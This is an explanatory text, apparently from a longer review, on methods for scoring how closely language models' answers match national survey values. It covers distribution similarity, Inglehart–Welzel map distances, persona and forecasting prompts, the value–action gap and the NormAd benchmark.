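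### Similarity between two response distributions

Durmus and colleagues score a model on each question by comparing its distribution with a country's, then average over the questions. Let P be the shares of people who chose each option, Q the model's probabilities for the same options, and M the midpoint between them:

M = (P + Q) ÷ 2

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ M)

Similarity = 1 − √JSD

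The sums are over the answer options, and an option with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. The distance ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. Similarity is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

The military-rule question shows how this works. Agarwal and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B, another small model from Meta, put 99% of its probability on "very bad". Rounding that up to 100% keeps the arithmetic short:

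| Answer | India (P) | Model (Q) | Midpoint (M) | P log₂(P ÷ M) | Q log₂(Q ÷ M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0.19 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Very bad | 0.17 | 1 | 0.585 | −0.303 | 0.773 |
| Somewhat bad | 0.11 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.110 | 0 |
| Somewhat good | 0.23 | 0 | 0.115 | 0.230 | 0 |
| Very good | 0.30 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.527 | 0.773 |

Adding half of each total gives a JSD of 0.650. Its square root is 0.806, so the model's similarity to India is 0.19. In the United States, 63% said "very bad", 19% "somewhat bad", 13% "somewhat good" and 4% "very good". Counting the remaining 1% as refusals, the two totals are 0.136 and 0.295, and the similarity is 0.54. If the model's last 1% is spread evenly over the other four answers, the scores rise to 0.22 and 0.57. Natural logarithms would give 0.33 and 0.61 instead of 0.19 and 0.54, so scores from two studies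 are comparable only if both used the same logarithm base.

The model's answers are closer to those of Americans than to those of Indians, but they match neither country's spread, so they don't show that the model has American views. More than a third of Americans did not say "very bad", and 17% thought military rule would be somewhat or very good, answers the model almost never gave. India and the United States are more similar to each other on this question (0.48) than the model is to India.

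A program that picked one of the five replies at random would also score 0.54 for the United States, and it would score 0.86 for India. It has no views on military rule, but it scores well for India because Indian respondents were so divided that their answers resemble an even split. So a low score can come from the wrong opinion or from too much confidence, and a high score can come from having no consistent answer.

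The formula also ignores the order of the options. A model that always replied "somewhat bad" would score only 0.21 for the United States, although most Americans gave an answer very close in meaning. The model that always replies "very bad" would still score 0.54 if the 19% of Americans who said "somewhat bad" and the 4% who said "very good" had swapped answers, because its score depends only on how many people chose its exact answer.

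Durmus and colleagues applied the method in 2023 to one of Anthropic's models. When they named no country, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, though, the model's answers were much more concentrated on one option than those of any population. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the United States, 41% of people chose that answer, compared with 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia. The model could therefore be closest to Western countries without answering like a typical group of Westerners. The result is out of date for current models, but later researchers, including Agarwal and colleagues, have kept the scoring rule.

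### Distance on the Inglehart–Welzel map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used answers to ten survey questions to place countries on a map with two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. The vertical axis runs from traditional values to secular values, which place less emphasis on religion, authority and the traditional family.

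Eight of the questions concern happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride. The other two are indexes, one of political priorities and one of the qualities people want children to have.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map from 393,536 people's responses to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They first put the ten questions on a common scale, so that a ten-point question would not outweigh a four-point one. They then used principal component analysis, a method that looks for the weighted sum of the answers that captures as much of the variation between people as possible, and then for a second sum unrelated to the first. After a rotation that makes the two sums easier to interpret, each person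 has two scores, PC1 and PC2, which become map coordinates:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's position is the average of its people's coordinates. To place a model, Tao and colleagues asked it the same ten questions and put its answers through the same weights. Its distance from a country is then the length of the straight line between the two points:

d = √[(x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)²]

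Unlike the comparison of distributions, this rule accounts for the order of the options, but it ignores disagreement within a country. A model that always gave the same answers could be at distance zero from a country whose people disagreed widely, if the averages matched. The two components also explain only 39% of the variation in the data, so two respondents with quite different answers can be placed at the same point, for example if one is more trusting and the other more tolerant of homosexuality.

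Tao and colleagues compared 107 countries and territories with five OpenAI models released between 2020 (GPT-3) and 2024 (GPT-4o). Their prompt began "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", and they averaged over ten variants of this sentence for every model except GPT-3. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland, but 4.10 from Jordan, 4.00 from Libya and 3.95 from Ghana. The models' positions were most similar on self-expression, while those on the secular axis varied with no trend over time.

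The team then used a persona prompt, telling each model that it was a human being born and living in a named country. GPT-4o's average distance from the countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57. Its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, which suggests that the model had a good deal of information about Jordanian values that its default answers didn't reflect. But the persona made the match worse, or no better, for 29% of countries. The distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan, and it also rose for Switzerland and Luxembourg.

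### Correlation across topics

Rystrøm and colleagues use a rule that compares many topics at once. For each topic, they calculate the share of a population that is in favour. On the military-rule question, this share would be 53% for India and 17% for the United States. They calculate the same share for a model's output, then check whether the topics come in the same order of popularity for both. If d is the difference between a topic's two ranks and n is the number of topics, the Spearman rank correlation, when no two topics tie, is:

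ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

It is 1 when the order is identical, around 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The fictional figures below show what it measures:

| Topic | Country in favour | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the environment | 70% | 98% | 72% |
| A large role for religion | 60% | 95% | 48% |
| Divorce | 50% | 93% | 58% |
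| Abortion | 35% | 91% | 40% |
| A leader who ignores parliament | 20% | 90% | 15% |
| Correlation with the country | | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Model A scores a perfect 1.0, although it produces overwhelming support for everything, including a leader whom 80% of the country does not favour. Model B is never more than 12 points off, but it ranks divorce above religion, which makes Σd² equal to 2 and lowers the correlation to 0.9. The rule is good for checking whether a model puts a society's priorities in the right order, but it can't show whether the model overstates support for all of them.

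Rystrøm and colleagues also replaced the usual direct questions, which tend to make models agree too readily and which few chatbot users ask. They told the models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down the responses. GPT-3.5 then labelled each imagined response as for, against or neither. The prompts were in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese and didn't name a country, so the language was the only clue to whose opinions the researchers wanted.

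They tested three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-4o. The best correlations with survey results were around 0.4, while most of the countries they studied correlate with one another at between 0.7 and 0.95. The country figures use a slightly different kind of correlation, but the gap is large enough that the countries clearly resemble each other more than any model resembled one of them. Part of the explanation is that the same model often gave different results on the same topic. A model's consistency predicted its score better than its ability in the language did.

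Models that were better at a language did not reliably align better with its speakers' values. Language skill and alignment rose together in all four languages for the Gemma models, but only in English for the OpenAI models, and the more capable OpenAI models aligned less well in Dutch. Five of the six models matched American values better than local ones in Dutch, compared with three in Danish and none in Portuguese. This variation doesn't fit a simple American bias, which would be similar in every language. The models predate the current generation, so the exact pattern may no longer hold.

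### Twenty countries on Hofstede's dimensions

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, gave the Values Survey Module to ten models, five American and five Chinese, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5. Each model answered as an average person from each of 20 countries, three times in each of 20 languages. The personas' average answers were very similar across countries, staying near the middle of almost every dimension, while the published scores of real countries varied widely.

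This creates a problem for scoring. India's published scores are close to the global average, so a model that always gives middling answers will seem to understand India well. By plain distance, India was in fact the best-matched country. Sukiennik and colleagues correct for this with a deviation ratio:

Deviation ratio = country's average distance from the global average ÷ model's average distance from the country

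The United States came first at 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13 and Japan at 1.03. India fell to 1.02. China scored 0.87, Indonesia 0.76 and Bangladesh, in last place, 0.59. The Chinese and American models both matched the United States better than they matched China.

The numerator is also the error a model would make if it always answered with the global average. A ratio below 1 therefore means that the global average was closer to the country's published scores than the models' answers were. This was true for 15 of the 20 countries, which is more striking than the ranking. For example, the models' answers with the Bangladesh persona were, on average, further from Bangladesh's published scores than the global average was.

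The ratio is itself biased towards countries far from the global average. If a country is 24 points from the average and a model's error is 12 points, the ratio is 2. If another country is 6 points from the average and the model's error is 6 points, the ratio is only 1, even though the error is half as large. This bias, as well as better answers, could contribute to America's lead.

Sukiennik and colleagues found that countries whose languages have more web content got better alignment scores, and they suggest adding training data from countries with less. This is plausible, but they also report that the United States is far above every other country in both web content and alignment, and one extreme point can produce a strong correlation almost by itself. All of these comparisons also use published scores in the way the survey's manual warns against.

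### The map in 2026

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the map study with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused too many questions. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, did not answer whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable. The other ten, including the four Chinese models, all fell in the self-expression half of the map.

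A model can land in that half without resembling a Western country, although Nguyen and Ahmad treat this result as confirmation of a Western bias. Two small versions of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, were so far up the secular axis that they didn't fit on the printed chart. GPT-4o was at (3.66, 0.18) and the smaller GPT-4o mini was at (6.05, −1.72). They were about 3.1 units apart, which is more than GPT-4o's average distance from the 107 countries in the earlier study.

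Models told to answer as a human being can also be compared with the average of Nguyen and Ahmad's 88 countries, which is at (0.38, −0.01) because of how they built their map. GPT-4o was about 3.3 units from that point. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only 2026 model in the group, was the closest, at (1.28, 0.39), about 1 unit away. However, one model isn't enough to show a trend, and changing only the tone of the prompt moved some models by up to 2.4 units.

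Coordinates from different studies are also not fully interchangeable. Tao and colleagues fitted their components to individuals' answers. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) did the same and extended the method to models that anyone can download. Nguyen and Ahmad fitted theirs to country averages, which vary much less than individuals' answers do. A given difference in answers therefore looks larger on their map, which may partly explain why some models ended up so far out.

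The newest models placed on the map are Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compares them with 40 countries over four waves of the World Values Survey, and measures separately two abilities that a single distance combines. Snapshot alignment is whether a model places a country correctly according to its latest survey. Change alignment is whether the model also gets the direction and speed of change right, including any reversals. The models were better at snapshot alignment.

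The study also checks which survey year a model's portrayal of a country most resembles when the prompt names no year. This matters most where a trend in opinion has reversed, because a model can continue the earlier trend.

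## What a value-alignment score can show

A high value-alignment score means different things depending on how the tester questions the model. To compare a model with Indonesians on the morality of drinking alcohol, a tester can record the model's default answer, ask it to answer as an Indonesian (a persona prompt) or ask it how an Indonesian would answer (a forecasting prompt). All three tests can use the same question, answer options and scoring rule, with the same survey percentages as the answer key.

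### Predicting an opinion and sharing it

A forecasting prompt asks for a fact about other people's opinions, and someone can get that fact right without sharing the opinion. A pollster can correctly predict who will win an election and vote for another candidate. This is even clearer with a model, because a tester can ask it about countries whose people disagree. Jordanians, for example, are much more religious than the world average and Chinese people much less, so a model that predicts both groups' answers correctly can't agree with both.

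A model can score well at forecasting a country's answers whether or not its own default answers resemble them. But it is very unlikely to score well for several countries with different opinions unless it has learned something about those countries. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model knows about the countries, but poor evidence that it shares their opinions. The two may be weakly linked, since a model trained on a lot of Indonesian text might both predict Indonesians' answers well and answer more like them by default. A tester who wants to know the model's default answers can ask for them directly.

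The model has to be tested on several countries, because one that ignored the country's name and always gave its default answers would still seem to forecast well for any country those answers resembled. GPT-4o's default answers put it very close to Finland on the Inglehart–Welzel map, for example, so it could have seemed to predict the Finns' answers without knowing anything about them.

Persona prompts fall between the other two kinds. A model needs some knowledge of Indonesians to answer convincingly as one, but it may not share the values it expresses. The task is also less precise than a forecast. About 17% of Indians told pollsters that military rule would be very bad, so a model that gives this answer as an Indian is answering realistically, but it still gets a low score. A model can also score low because it kept to its default answers, even if it could have predicted the country's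 opinions.

One objection is that a language model has no values apart from its outputs. If so, all three prompts just produce text, and it seems arbitrary to treat one output as the model's own opinion and another as a report of someone else's.

Language models may well have no inner convictions, but predicting a population's values still differs from agreeing with them. Most users who ask for advice don't ask the model to speak for Indonesians, so a model could predict Indonesian opinion perfectly and still usually recommend wine to people planning a party. A tester can compare that tendency with what people in some country would recommend. "Agreement" then means only that the answers a model gives when it isn't asked to speak for anyone resemble a population's answers.

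The objection is a bigger problem for the idea that a default answer reveals a value. When people fill in a questionnaire, one answer counts as evidence of a trait partly because other answers fit with it. Someone who agrees with "I plan ahead" will usually disagree with "I rarely plan ahead". *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compares the replies of 56 models to statements worded in opposite directions. It concludes that the models' apparent consistency comes mostly from response bias, a tendency to answer in a certain way regardless of what the statement means.

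Response bias can strongly affect models' answers. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites results for 56 models in which those that agreed more with a set of statements also tended to agree more with the opposite statements, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.81. In people, the correlations were between −0.69 and −0.82. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. These results come from psychological questionnaires, so the percentages may not carry over to surveys of national values. But a model that agrees that religion is important should disagree when the statement is reversed, and a single default answer can't show whether it would.

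### Four models and four kinds of prompt

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, from July 2026, measures how much prompt framing matters. One version of each prompt contained only the survey question, in the local language. The others added a line such as "I am from Egypt", "Answer as if you are from Egypt" or "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?"

The line about the user's own country is the most realistic, because people do mention where they live, but it is also the hardest to judge. An Egyptian who asks about religion may or may not want the answer most Egyptians would give, and the paper takes no position on whether the model should adapt.

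Each model gave one answer for every combination of question, country and prompt. Where the options have an order, the researchers measured the number of steps between the model's answer and people's answers, scaled so that the two extreme options are 1 apart. For example, excluding refusals, about 21% of Indian respondents called military rule "very bad", 14% "somewhat bad", 28% "somewhat good" and 37% "very good". A model that answers "very bad" is on average 0.605 away from an Indian respondent, and one that answers "somewhat good" is 0.309 away. If a forecasting prompt made a model switch from "very bad" to "somewhat good", its gain would be 0.296.

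The table gives each prompt's average gain over the model's answer to the plain question in English. A negative number means the prompt moved the model's answers away from people's.

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
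| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasting worked best for three of the four models. It reduced GPT-5.4's average distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because no single answer can match a divided population. For example, the best available answer for India on military rule, "somewhat good", is still 0.309 away. Claude's results were nearly the same with all three country prompts. Gemini's narrow lead is less impressive because it gave usable answers to only 79.0% of the forecasting questions, compared with 96.7% for GPT-5.4.

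A large change in a model's answers didn't guarantee a large gain. Forecasting prompts moved Qwen's answers by an average of 0.255 but brought them only 0.034 closer to people's. For Britain, Canada and the United States, the prompts made Qwen's answers worse. GPT-5.4 gained between 0.010 and 0.025 for these countries, compared with an average of 0.114 for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. The score measures improvement over the default answer, which leaves less room for gains where the default is already fairly close, so a larger gain for Jordan doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 has learned more about Jordanians than about Americans.

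Regional models did not have an advantage. Jais, a model built for Arabic, lost 0.022 on the three Arabic-speaking countries when predicting, while the four larger models gained between 0.036 and 0.121. YandexGPT did slightly better than GPT-5.4 when playing a Russian (0.020 against 0.012) but much worse when predicting one (0.010 against 0.081). Both regional models are small, and their size may explain these results better than their origin does.

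The mistakes also look like gaps in knowledge. GPT-5.4 and Qwen gained the most on questions about religion and science (0.187 each), where differences between countries are well known. Trust in institutions was much harder to predict. GPT-5.4 failed to predict that Chinese respondents report far more trust than average, and it greatly overestimated Indian respondents' trust. GPT-5.4 had to predict what Chinese people think, so its error is better described as a wrong prediction than as a disagreement with them about their government.

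Every version of the prompt, including the forecast, told the model to choose the option that "best matches your view" if it was unsure. In the forecast prompt, this contradicts the request to predict someone else's view, and it may have pulled some forecasts back towards the default answer. If so, the real advantage of forecasting is larger than the table shows.

A model could score perfectly on every question and still get the connections between answers wrong. In a country where half the people call religion very important and the same half think divorce is wrong, a model could match both percentages but assign the two opinions independently. Only a quarter of its simulated people would then hold both. Tests that check one question at a time would not detect this error. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested several ways of making models represent demographic groups and found that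 none reproduced these connections. That is a serious omission for anyone interested in cultural values, because theories such as Hofstede's depend on which answers go together.

### Three assumptions behind the scores

Researchers who describe a model as aligned with a culture usually assume that the result would hold if the test changed slightly. They may also assume that the result applies to issues they didn't test, or that a prompt can make the model represent a different culture. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested each of these assumptions on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

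A stability test changed only the format of 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. It reversed the order of the options, so that a list might start with "not at all important" instead of "very important", or asked for a number instead of words. All five models' answers changed significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison. So reversing a list could move a model's answers further than the typical distance between one country and the 15-country average.

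Newer models have a similar problem. Nguyen and Ahmad examined 117 usable pairs of a model and a question from the Inglehart–Welzel map. In 49 of them (42%), measurement noise was greater than the differences between models. If rewording a question changes a model's answer more than switching to another model does, the question can't show which model is more secular.

Khan and colleagues also tested stability without asking about values directly. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in contrasting styles for each of Hofstede's six dimensions, such as individualist and collectivist. The researchers then measured which version the models preferred, varying the rating method, the number of points on the scale, the role the model played and whether it had to explain its reasoning. Of the 24 effects they tested, 13 were statistically significant at the 1% level. Asking for reasoning had a large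 effect on preferences between long-term and short-term letters (0.770) but almost none on preferences about power distance (0.015).

These results are harder to interpret than the survey's. Some of the changes aren't trivial, because a career coach may reasonably care about different things from a hiring manager. The rewritten letters may differ in quality as well as culture, and a model that prefers the better letter isn't necessarily expressing a value.

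To test whether results extend to other issues, Khan and colleagues had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire on behalf of 65 countries. They grouped the countries using all six of its dimensions, then checked whether one or two dimensions produced the same groups. The match was close to chance with one or two dimensions, and rose above 0.8 (1 is a perfect match) only with most of the six.

But the same thing happened with the published scores of real countries, so the failure is not specific to language models. Countries that are similarly individualist can differ in other ways, so a researcher who measures a model's individualism learns little about whether it resembles Japan in general. The design also tests the assumption only indirectly, through the grouping of countries. Each model answered for just 13 countries, so differences between models may also have affected the groups.

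The steering test used the same 180 survey questions. The researchers asked the models to answer as people from each of 15 countries would, first with a prompt from earlier research and then with one that software had optimised using half of the questions. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries with the earlier prompt, and 1.94 times with the optimised one. Another country's real answers would therefore usually have been a better guide to a country's opinions than the model's answers were.

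A ratio of 6.14 probably exaggerates the failure. A country's result summarises many people, while a model has to pick one option per question. If the summary is an average, countries will tend to score near the middle of the scale and close to one another, so any individual citizen might also look like an outlier. The drop to 1.94 also shows that much of the distance depended on the prompt. This fits the 2026 results, in which forecasting moved newer models closer to most countries but did not close the gap.

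In Khan and colleagues' final example, the answer format determined the conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose between saving people in one country or another, and reported that it values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries in pairs, and GPT-4o also favoured some countries over others when it had to choose one. When they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time.

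Neither format shows what GPT-4o "really" values. Developers train models to say that all lives are equal, so the neutral answer may reflect only this training. The forced choices may still be informative about situations with no neutral option, such as ranking aid projects. But publishing only one of the two results would mislead readers.

Khan and colleagues don't claim that such tests are fundamentally invalid. They accept that stable or steerable preferences may exist in narrow cases and cite four papers that argue for this, including the one by Mazeika and colleagues. They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance, as many social scientists do, and look for changes that would overturn their results.

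### Scenarios in place of survey questions

Other researchers have tried to fix the questions, because direct questions about values often produce refusals or noncommittal answers. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) found in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* that 40% of a small Qwen model's direct answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10. A small Llama model refused 10% of questions with a simple persona prompt and 30% with a more detailed one.

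They replaced the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map with 600 dilemmas about family, work and law, half of which they kept for testing. In place of "How important is religion in your life?", for example, the model reads that a company may exchange religious holidays for elective ones, and it must support or oppose the policy. The researchers don't wait for a written answer. They read off the raw scores that the model computes for printing "A" and "B", and convert them into a probability:

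P = e^(score of secular option) ÷ [e^(score of secular option) + e^(score of traditional option)]

If the secular option scores 2 and the traditional one scores 1, P is 0.73. The other axis works the same way, with self-expression and survival options. Dang and colleagues randomly decide which option is A, so that a preference for one letter should cancel out over many dilemmas.

This removes refusals, since the calculation always gives a number. It is less certain that the number measures the same value as the survey question. A devout Hindu at a company that closes only for Christian holidays has a good religious reason to support elective holidays, and someone with no religion might oppose them because they complicate the schedule. Dang and colleagues checked by giving 65 Vietnamese people both the survey questions and the matching dilemmas. For six of the ten values, people's survey answers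 significantly predicted their choices in the dilemmas on at least one statistical test. For the other four, there is no good evidence that the dilemma and the question measure the same thing, at least in Vietnam.

Converting P back to the survey's scale is also a problem, because a probability of 0.9 means that a model almost always picks one side of a dilemma, while a person who rates the importance of God at 9 out of 10 cares a great deal about God. Someone can be certain about a holiday policy without caring much about it.

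Dang and colleagues also tried to move three small models towards the values of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. The more successful of their two prompts described a typical citizen, based on the country's average survey answers. They then measured the models' distance from those same averages, so the prompt already contained much of the answer. A better score therefore shows that a model can apply a stated opinion to a dilemma, which is useful, but not that it had learned the opinion beforehand.

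Their other method, activation steering, changes the model's internal calculations. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, h. Dang and colleagues calculated how this list differs, on average, when a dilemma comes with the secular option and when it comes with the traditional one. They added a multiple of the difference, v, while the model was answering:

new h = h + αv

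Increasing α pushes the model further, up to about 0.5 or 0.6, but increasing it beyond that has no effect. Combining steering with the detailed prompt brought the models closer to the four countries than either method alone. But the researchers had chosen α to minimise the distance to those countries on other dilemmas, so the score measures how far they could move the model, not what it had learned about Denmark or Vietnam.

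Steering also changed values it wasn't meant to change. Moving a model along one axis of the map moved it along the other by 72% to 81% as much. Adding the prompt lowered this to 53% for Llama, but only to 73% for Gemma and 74% for Qwen. The two axes are also correlated among real countries (0.474), so the models may have learned a genuine pattern. The linked movement is still a problem for developers who want a model to represent a country that doesn't fit the pattern, such as one that is secular but places little value on self-expression. In the worst case, steering also lowered Gemma's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 60.8% to 53.0%.

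### GYROval and the ranking of models

Didenko and colleagues designed GYROval to find out which changes affect a model's score. Its 224 scenarios cover every combination of seven themes (such as family and work), four roles and eight specific values once. In the four roles, the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges another person's behaviour. Each scenario offers two legitimate options, and the score is the share of answers on the secular or the "emancipative" side, which favours personal freedom over obedience. Twenty models took the test in English, and eleven of them also took it in Russian.

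The scores depended heavily on the model's role. On average, models chose the secular or emancipative option 57% of the time when acting as an agent and 80% when judging someone else. GigaChat 2 Max, a Russian model, varied by 46 percentage points between roles on the emancipative scale, while DeepSeek V3.2 varied by only 7. A statement such as "this model is 70% emancipative" is therefore nearly meaningless without a description of the scenarios.

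The ranking of the models was more stable. Between roles, the average rank correlation was 0.65 on the emancipative scale and 0.35 on the secular one. Because different roles use different scenarios, even perfectly stable models would not reach 1, and Didenko and colleagues put the realistic maximum at 0.80 and 0.56. The ranking changed less between English and Russian, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.79. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales, whereas T-Lite, a smaller Russian model, rose from 19th to 4th on the emancipative scale when its role changed. GYROval can therefore identify the models at the extremes, but a difference of a few places in the middle means very little.

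This partly answers the worry about stability, because it shows that models can differ consistently even when their individual scores vary. However, Didenko and colleagues used a single prompt template and never varied the order of the options in the main test. In 129 of the 141 scenarios that they could classify automatically, the option that counted towards the score came second. A model that tended to choose the second option would look secular and emancipative in every role and theme, and this alone could make its rank stable. They report that a pilot study found no substantial order effect, but they have no record of how many models or scenarios it included.

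GYROval also has no human results to compare with, so it measures only a model's orientation. It can show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses emancipative options more often than GPT-5, but not whether either model answers like Danes or Indonesians. A researcher would have to give the scenarios to people in each country before using it to measure cultural value alignment.

### Stated values and choices

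Even if a model's stated values were stable and matched a country's perfectly, it might still make choices that don't fit them. People do this too. Psychologists call it the value–action gap and have studied it especially in environmental behaviour, such as recycling among students in Hong Kong. A student may care about waste and still throw a bottle in the nearest bin because the recycling point is far away or friends are waiting.

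Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, looked for a similar gap in language models with a test called ValueActionLens. It covers 56 values, including loyalty, equality and social power, in 132 settings that each combine one of 12 countries with a topic such as health or religion. In one task, the model states how far it agrees with a value in a given setting. In another, it chooses between an action that expresses the value and one that goes against it. Shen and colleagues average the results of each task over eight versions of the prompt.

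The paper describes the gap as substantial. Its main measure is an F1 score, which here depends on how well the two tasks agree about the values a model rejects. A score of 1 would mean perfect consistency. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.564, and GPT-3.5 scored lowest, at 0.179. Scores were often lower for African and Asian countries. For example, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda.

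The models look more consistent when judged by how often they contradicted themselves than by their F1 scores. The seven models contradicted themselves in between 14% (GPT-4o) and 19% (GPT-3.5) of the 7,392 cases. The F1 scores look much worse because models accept most values, so a modest number of contradictions can outweigh the few cases in which a model rejects a value both times. Some agreement would also happen by chance. A model that randomly accepted 75% of values in each task would contradict itself 37.5% of the time. The seven models were more consistent than that, but their contradiction rates are still high for someone who wants to predict a model's choices from its stated values.

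Some of the contradictions may also come from the labels. In a setting about work in India, a model rejected "social power" but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and keep everyone to a timetable. Shen and colleagues count these choices as endorsing social power, though they could equally describe a competent manager. In another case, a model endorsed loyalty to a religious group in the United States but chose to criticise fellow members publicly over disagreements. That is closer to a real conflict, although many loyal people criticise their own group.

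The causes of the gap can't be quite the same in models as in people. The student with the bottle is short of time or finds the better action inconvenient, but a model can select either written action with equal effort. The likelier causes are the wording of the options and the details that a concrete situation adds to an abstract value. A model may reject obedience in general but favour it when the prompt mentions a child near a busy road. People do this too, and in such cases the specific choice may be better than the general statement.

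Results from other tests suggest that the gap can be wider when the tasks have less in common. Didenko and colleagues cite research in which the values models stated correlated below 0.3 with their behaviour in a donation task. They also describe STONIC, a benchmark that compares several ways of eliciting values from the same model. The median rank correlation between a multiple-choice questionnaire and the model's free-text responses to everyday situations was 0.04. The host who asks for a dinner menu will get free text, so a questionnaire score is almost no help in predicting whether the menu will include wine.

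## Judging whether behaviour is socially acceptable

Adding wine to the menu would be a mistake if the Indonesian guests disapproved of it. Whether they would disapprove is a question about social norms, and tests of social norms are hard to classify as tests of either knowledge or values. "People here disapprove of eating with the left hand" is a fact that researchers can check by asking them, but it is a fact about what those people consider unacceptable. A visitor can know it and still think the rule is silly.

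Answering a norm question correctly is therefore similar to forecasting a survey result, since a model can do either without sharing the opinion. Norm questions also differ from questions about preschool snacks, because people don't always do what they approve of. Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cultural Compass* that "norm" can mean a group's average behaviour or a shared expectation. If most drivers in a city break the speed limit, speeding is average behaviour there, but people may still expect one another to slow down near a school.

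The wording of a norm doesn't always show whether it describes what people do or prescribes what they should do. Cheng and colleagues label norms as prescriptive if they read like commands and as descriptive if they state a practice. They label a Sudanese norm about arriving on time as prescriptive. But they label a Singaporean norm that one "must always" address the eldest person in a household politely as descriptive, even though "must" sounds like a command. Sentences in etiquette guides often do both. For example, "Guests take off their shoes" describes a practice and is also an instruction to visitors.

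### How NormAd works

The left-hand story comes from *NormAd*, a benchmark of short stories that each end by asking whether someone's behaviour was socially acceptable. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) designed it to measure whether models can adapt to a culture as well as know about it. Agarwal and colleagues later used it as one of their tests of Indian models.

They took descriptions of basic etiquette, eating, visiting and gifts for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to the customs of different countries. They used GPT-4 to turn each description into a rule of thumb, a more general value behind the rule, and a story of up to five sentences. They told it to write rules about actions that are appropriate in the country but inappropriate elsewhere. The stories could not mention anyone's nationality, name a real place or explain the mistake, since any of these would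 give away the answer.

Each story is labelled "yes" if the character follows the rule, "no" if the character breaks it, and "neutral" if the character disregards a completely different rule. For neutral stories, the instructions to GPT-4 gave the correct answer as "irrelevant", but the option shown to the models under test is "neither". The first release had 943 yes stories, 875 no stories and 815 neutral ones.

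Crowd workers in the United States, Mexico and India checked samples of the material. Their majority verdict matched the label 87% of the time, so a difference of a few points between two models may not mean much. Rao and colleagues also acknowledge that the Cultural Atlas describes only each country's dominant culture.

A model judges every story three times, each time with different information. For the guest who eats with her left hand at a friend's dinner, the correct answer is always "no", but the task changes:

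| Level | Information given with the story | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Country | India | Recall that many Indians avoid eating with the left hand, and notice that the guest did so |
| Country and value | India; respect for hygiene at meals | Work out which custom the value refers to, and apply it |
| Rule | People should eat with their right hand | Compare what the guest did with the rule |

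Comparing a model's answers across the levels is supposed to separate recalling a norm from applying one. Suppose a model answers correctly when the prompt states the rule, but wrongly answers "yes, acceptable" when the prompt gives only the word "India". It can evidently apply the rule, so it probably hasn't learned the custom or failed to recall it. If it answers "yes" even with the rule in the prompt, teaching it more about India won't help.

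The middle level is closer to the position of a thoughtful guest in an unfamiliar house. A guest who has never heard about the left hand, but knows that the hosts care about hygiene at meals, might at least watch how other people eat before starting. A model can't watch anyone, so the value helps only if it prompts the model to recall the right custom.

### Recalling a rule and applying one

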